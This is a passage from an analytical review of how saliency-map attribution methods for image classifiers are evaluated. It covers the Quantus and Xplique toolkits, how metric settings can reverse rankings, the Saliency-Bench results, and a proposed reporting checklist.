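Linking two such tables through a method they share is unsafe, because the size of one method's lead over another depends on the test as much as the scores do. On ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM's deletion score is 10% lower than Grad-CAM's in Sahar and colleagues' table, and RISE's is 13% lower than Grad-CAM's in the original paper. This difference is weak evidence that RISE is better than ADAPT-CAM, since RISE's score is 68% lower than Grad-CAM's on VGG-16 in the survey.

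The order of two methods seems to carry over between papers better than their scores do. The six papers compare RISE with Grad-CAM on 15 combinations of network and dataset. RISE has the better deletion score in 13 of them, with one tie, and the better insertion score in 11. Several of these leads are tiny, and three of the four losses on insertion come from Zhang, Yin and Lee's paper. The results are still fairly good evidence that RISE usually beats Grad-CAM on deletion, but no single number from these papers predicts RISE's score in a new test.

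## What have shared toolkits and benchmarks standardised?

Toolkits have standardised much of the code that computes the metrics, and benchmarks add common test images and trained models, but the metrics' settings still vary from study to study. A standard would have to fix all four for scores from different papers to be comparable. To produce a single ranking, it would also need a rule for combining scores from several metrics, and someone would have to update it as networks and attribution methods change.

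### Shared code

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) presented *Quantus*, a Python library for scoring explanations. They built it partly because they thought many papers drew conclusions from one-sided and sometimes questionable tests. Earlier libraries were mostly for producing explanation maps. Hedström and colleagues counted two metrics each in Captum and AIX360, one in TorchRay and 27 in Quantus.

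| Category | Metrics | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | Whether pixels marked as important affect the output more |
| Localisation | 6 | Whether the map's values lie in a marked region |
| Robustness | 4 | Whether the map stays similar when the image changes slightly |
| Complexity | 3 | Whether the map uses few pixels |
| Axiomatic | 3 | Whether the map meets a formal requirement, such as adding up to the change in output |
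| Randomisation | 2 | Whether the map changes when the weights or labels are random |

With shared code, evaluators no longer have to implement each metric themselves, and anyone who runs the same function with the same settings follows the same procedure. That procedure may still differ from the one in the original paper. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that the metrics' inventors have not checked the library's versions. Differences are likely because papers often come without code, and some omit settings or even the exact definition, so the library's developers had to choose an interpretation where a paper was ambiguous.

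The Quantus code also changes over time. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* lists a fix for a bug in the options for normalising maps. A paper that used Quantus should therefore state the version as well as the metric. The same release notes include thanks to outside contributors, so the library has people maintaining it.

Xplique, a toolkit from DEEL, both produces maps and scores them (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022, *Xplique*). It is built for TensorFlow but also works with PyTorch and other frameworks. Its *API* lists ten metrics besides a stability score, including deletion, insertion, average drop, μ-fidelity and sparseness. According to the documentation, the number of steps can change a deletion score drastically. None of the metrics compares a map with an annotation, so a pointing game score requires other software.

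A third library, OpenXAI, supplies datasets as well as metrics, but it is less relevant to images. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) groups it with benchmarks for text, tables and graphs. Fresz and colleagues note that toolkits tend to be limited to certain types of data.

### The settings are still open

Pixel flipping in Quantus and deletion in Xplique are essentially the same test, but their default settings differ, according to the Quantus and DEEL documentation.

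| Setting | Quantus, pixel flipping | Xplique, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | Black | The value 0 |
| Step size | One pixel | A tenth of the image |
| Result | The whole curve, unless the user asks for the area | The area under the curve |

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Quantus takes 50,176 steps by default and Xplique takes ten. Few people would run 50,176 steps on a large network, but ten can hide real differences between maps. Suppose the probability falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0, reaching 0 after 1% of the image is removed with one map and after 9% with another. Measured finely, the deletion scores are 0.0045 and 0.0405. With ten equal steps, the evaluator first checks the probability after removing 10% of the image. By then it is 0 for both maps, so they both score 0.045.

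Quantus keeps the signs of a map's values by default, but the example code in the paper that introduced it takes absolute values, which DEEL advises against for maps with negative values. Users who copy the example could therefore remove pixels in a different order from those who rely on the default.

Faithfulness correlation also lets users choose the settings. The Quantus notebook *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* replaces 100 random sets of 224 pixels in each image with black. Nishankar and colleagues used the same Quantus function with only 20 sets, and both uses are legitimate.

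Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that such choices can reverse a ranking, by searching for settings that favour a particular method. They computed the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for the plain gradient, LRP and KernelSHAP (which approximates Shapley values). For each dataset they allowed 18 combinations of three step sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur), and maps with or without normalisation. All of these choices are common in published work.

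| Images | Settings | Gradient | KernelSHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Noise fill | 20.23 | 23.94 | 25.19 |
| MNIST digits | Blur fill | 22.96 | 24.87 | 19.31 |
| Chest X-rays | Starting settings | 23.28 | 22.06 | 21.31 |
| Chest X-rays | Chosen to favour the gradient | 19.61 | 19.99 | 25.86 |
| Chest X-rays | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 19.95 | 19.55 | 26.42 |
| Chest X-rays | Chosen to favour LRP | 47.42 | 45.30 | 43.53 |

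On MNIST, LRP moves from last place to first when the fill changes from noise to a blur. On the X-rays, each of the three methods ranks first under some combination. The scores seem to grow with the number of steps, so they are comparable only within a row.

The search had less effect on ImageNet, where the gradient came first under all four reported combinations. Its lead was very small under one of them, at 74.21 compared with 74.66 for KernelSHAP. The test used only 100 images, so it is weak evidence that the search affects results on photographs less.

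Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that localisation metrics are harder to manipulate because they usually have one setting or none, while faithfulness metrics have at least three. That is broadly right, although the pointing game's margin and its treatment of ties are settings too.

To remedy this, they rank the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and average the ranks. They divide each rank by the number of methods, so scores for three methods range from 0 (best) to 0.67 (worst). Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The standard deviations for KernelSHAP and the gradient were about 0.3, so the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

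Someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. On ImageNet the gradient had the worst mean rank, even though it came first in all four reported comparisons. It must have done much worse under other combinations, so a different list of allowed settings could have changed its position. Wickstrøm and colleagues concede that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. The ranks also depend on which methods are included, so mean ranks from different studies can't be compared.

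### Benchmarks with fixed images

Saliency-Bench goes further than the toolkits by supplying annotated images. Its eight datasets contain about 56,500 images in total and range in size from 361 pancreas scans to 17,654 security X-rays. Its tasks also include telling natural scenes from urban ones and recognising pet breeds. People marked the relevant regions for five of the datasets, and the other three use the outline of the foreground as a substitute.

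The paper tests six attribution methods on a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19, and adds attention maps from a ViT-B/16. The metrics are IoU, the pointing game and insertion. Eight datasets and two convolutional networks give 16 comparisons for each metric. The table shows how often each method scored best.

| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
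| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues name RISE and Grad-CAM as the most reliable methods, but their results support this only for RISE. Grad-CAM came first in only 3 of the 48 comparisons and had the lowest IoU in 12 of the 16 that used that metric. It had the lowest IoU on the lung and pancreas datasets with both networks, although the paper describes it as better than the other methods at finding the relevant regions in those scans.

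Some of the numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. On ResNet-18, the IoU scores for four of the eight datasets rise in the same order as the results table lists the methods. For any one dataset, a random order would match the table's with a probability of 1 in 720. Two of the metrics also seem inconsistent on the object dataset. RISE has an average IoU of 0.54 there, so on average at least 54% of the area it highlights must lie on the object. But the map's highest point, which is within that area, lands on the object only 26% of the time. This may have a harmless explanation, such as different processing of the maps for the two metrics.

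The pancreas dataset has a more basic problem, which is that its normal scans come from one archive and its scans with tumours from another. A classifier could learn to recognise the archive instead of the tumour, and a map that faithfully explained that classifier would miss the tumour and get a low IoU. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing the sources may have introduced bias. The test set is also tiny, at about 54 images (15% of 361).

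Saliency-Bench standardises the images but not the whole test. Its insertion test starts from a blank image, whereas RISE's original version starts from a blurred one, so its insertion scores shouldn't be compared with RISE's published ones. Saliency-Bench specifies the architectures and how to train them, but a team that trains its own copy will get different weights. It also has no rule for combining the three metrics into one ranking.

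Other benchmarks standardise different parts of the evaluation. FunnyBirds supplies images and a scoring procedure, but only for cartoon birds. LATEC covers far more metrics than Saliency-Bench and, unlike it, combines their results, using the mean rank. Nishankar and colleagues keep the images, backbones and Quantus settings constant in their comparison. They explain that studies using standard libraries still report conflicting findings because the studies use different fills, datasets and thresholds.

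In 2026, the AHA, ADAPT-CAM and PhaseWin papers all reported results on ImageNet, but on different selections of its photographs. Some researchers borrow a rival method's protocol. Schinagl and colleagues used MDA's, and Yuan and colleagues used FlashTrace's. Borrowing makes the new method's results comparable with those in one earlier paper, but it can carry over choices that suited the earlier method.

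### A checklist for reporting

Instead of making everyone run the same test, a standard could require everyone to describe the test they ran. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist of this kind in July 2026, for methods that divide a model's output among the input features. These items matter most for image metrics:

- the output explained, such as a logit or a probability (item 1);
- what counts as a feature, and whether the map's values are signed, smoothed or normalised (item 2);
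- the baseline, and how the method represents missing pixels (items 3 and 4);
- the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty (item 7);
- the result of at least one randomisation test (item 8);
- at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, preferably computed with Quantus (item 9).

Following the checklist would have resolved several questions that the RISE comparison left open, such as which output some of the papers tracked. But the checklist mainly covers how a paper produces its maps, and has less on how the paper scores them. The baseline in item 3, for example, is the attribution method's, which is separate from the fill used in a deletion test.

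Sarpong and Commey's own example describes Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 in some detail, including a baseline blurred with a width of 30 pixels and a path of 200 steps. But it gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the starting image, the step size or the number of test images, so a reader could reproduce the maps fairly closely but not the score. The example is more complete on stability, giving both the max-sensitivity of 0.18 and the size of the changes to the image.

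Adding the metric's own settings to item 9 would close most of this gap. Even then, two papers could follow the checklist and use different fills. Readers would know why the scores differ, but not which method was better. Sarpong and Commey propose the list for authors and reviewers, and it is not a formal standard.

### Should there be a single benchmark?

The main argument for a single benchmark is that it would make results comparable. Zhang and colleagues argue that results are hard to compare and reproduce without a standard framework. Nishankar and colleagues go further and consider reliable comparison across papers impossible while their settings differ. A fixed protocol would also limit selective reporting, because researchers could not try 18 combinations of settings and publish the most flattering one.

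Hedström and colleagues want more standardised evaluation too, but write that no metric suits every task. Quantus' guidelines advise against judging a method by one metric alone and recommend choosing metrics according to the task, the data and the audience. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend several different metrics and want papers to report where the metrics disagree. The strongest reason for this position is Shanklin and colleagues' argument that different uses of a map need different tests.

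A single benchmark would also give every developer the same target. AHA and PhaseWin already optimise deletion and insertion directly, and a fixed fill would make this easier. The required fill could even decide which methods score best. A black fill, for example, would favour the methods that Picard and colleagues proved optimal for linear models with that fill.

These objections apply mainly to a single score or ranking. They are much weaker against standardising the code, settings, images and weights for several tests, each for a stated use. A developer looking for shortcuts could use one test and a doctor locating lesions another, and results on each test would be comparable across papers. Developers could still optimise their methods for each test, so the organisers would need to keep some images private or replace them from time to time.

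Wickstrøm and colleagues propose an open database of results built with tools such as Quantus and OpenXAI. Scores alone would still depend on the settings each team chose. If the database also held the explanation maps and trained weights, other researchers could rescore old methods with a new fill without rebuilding each experiment from its paper.
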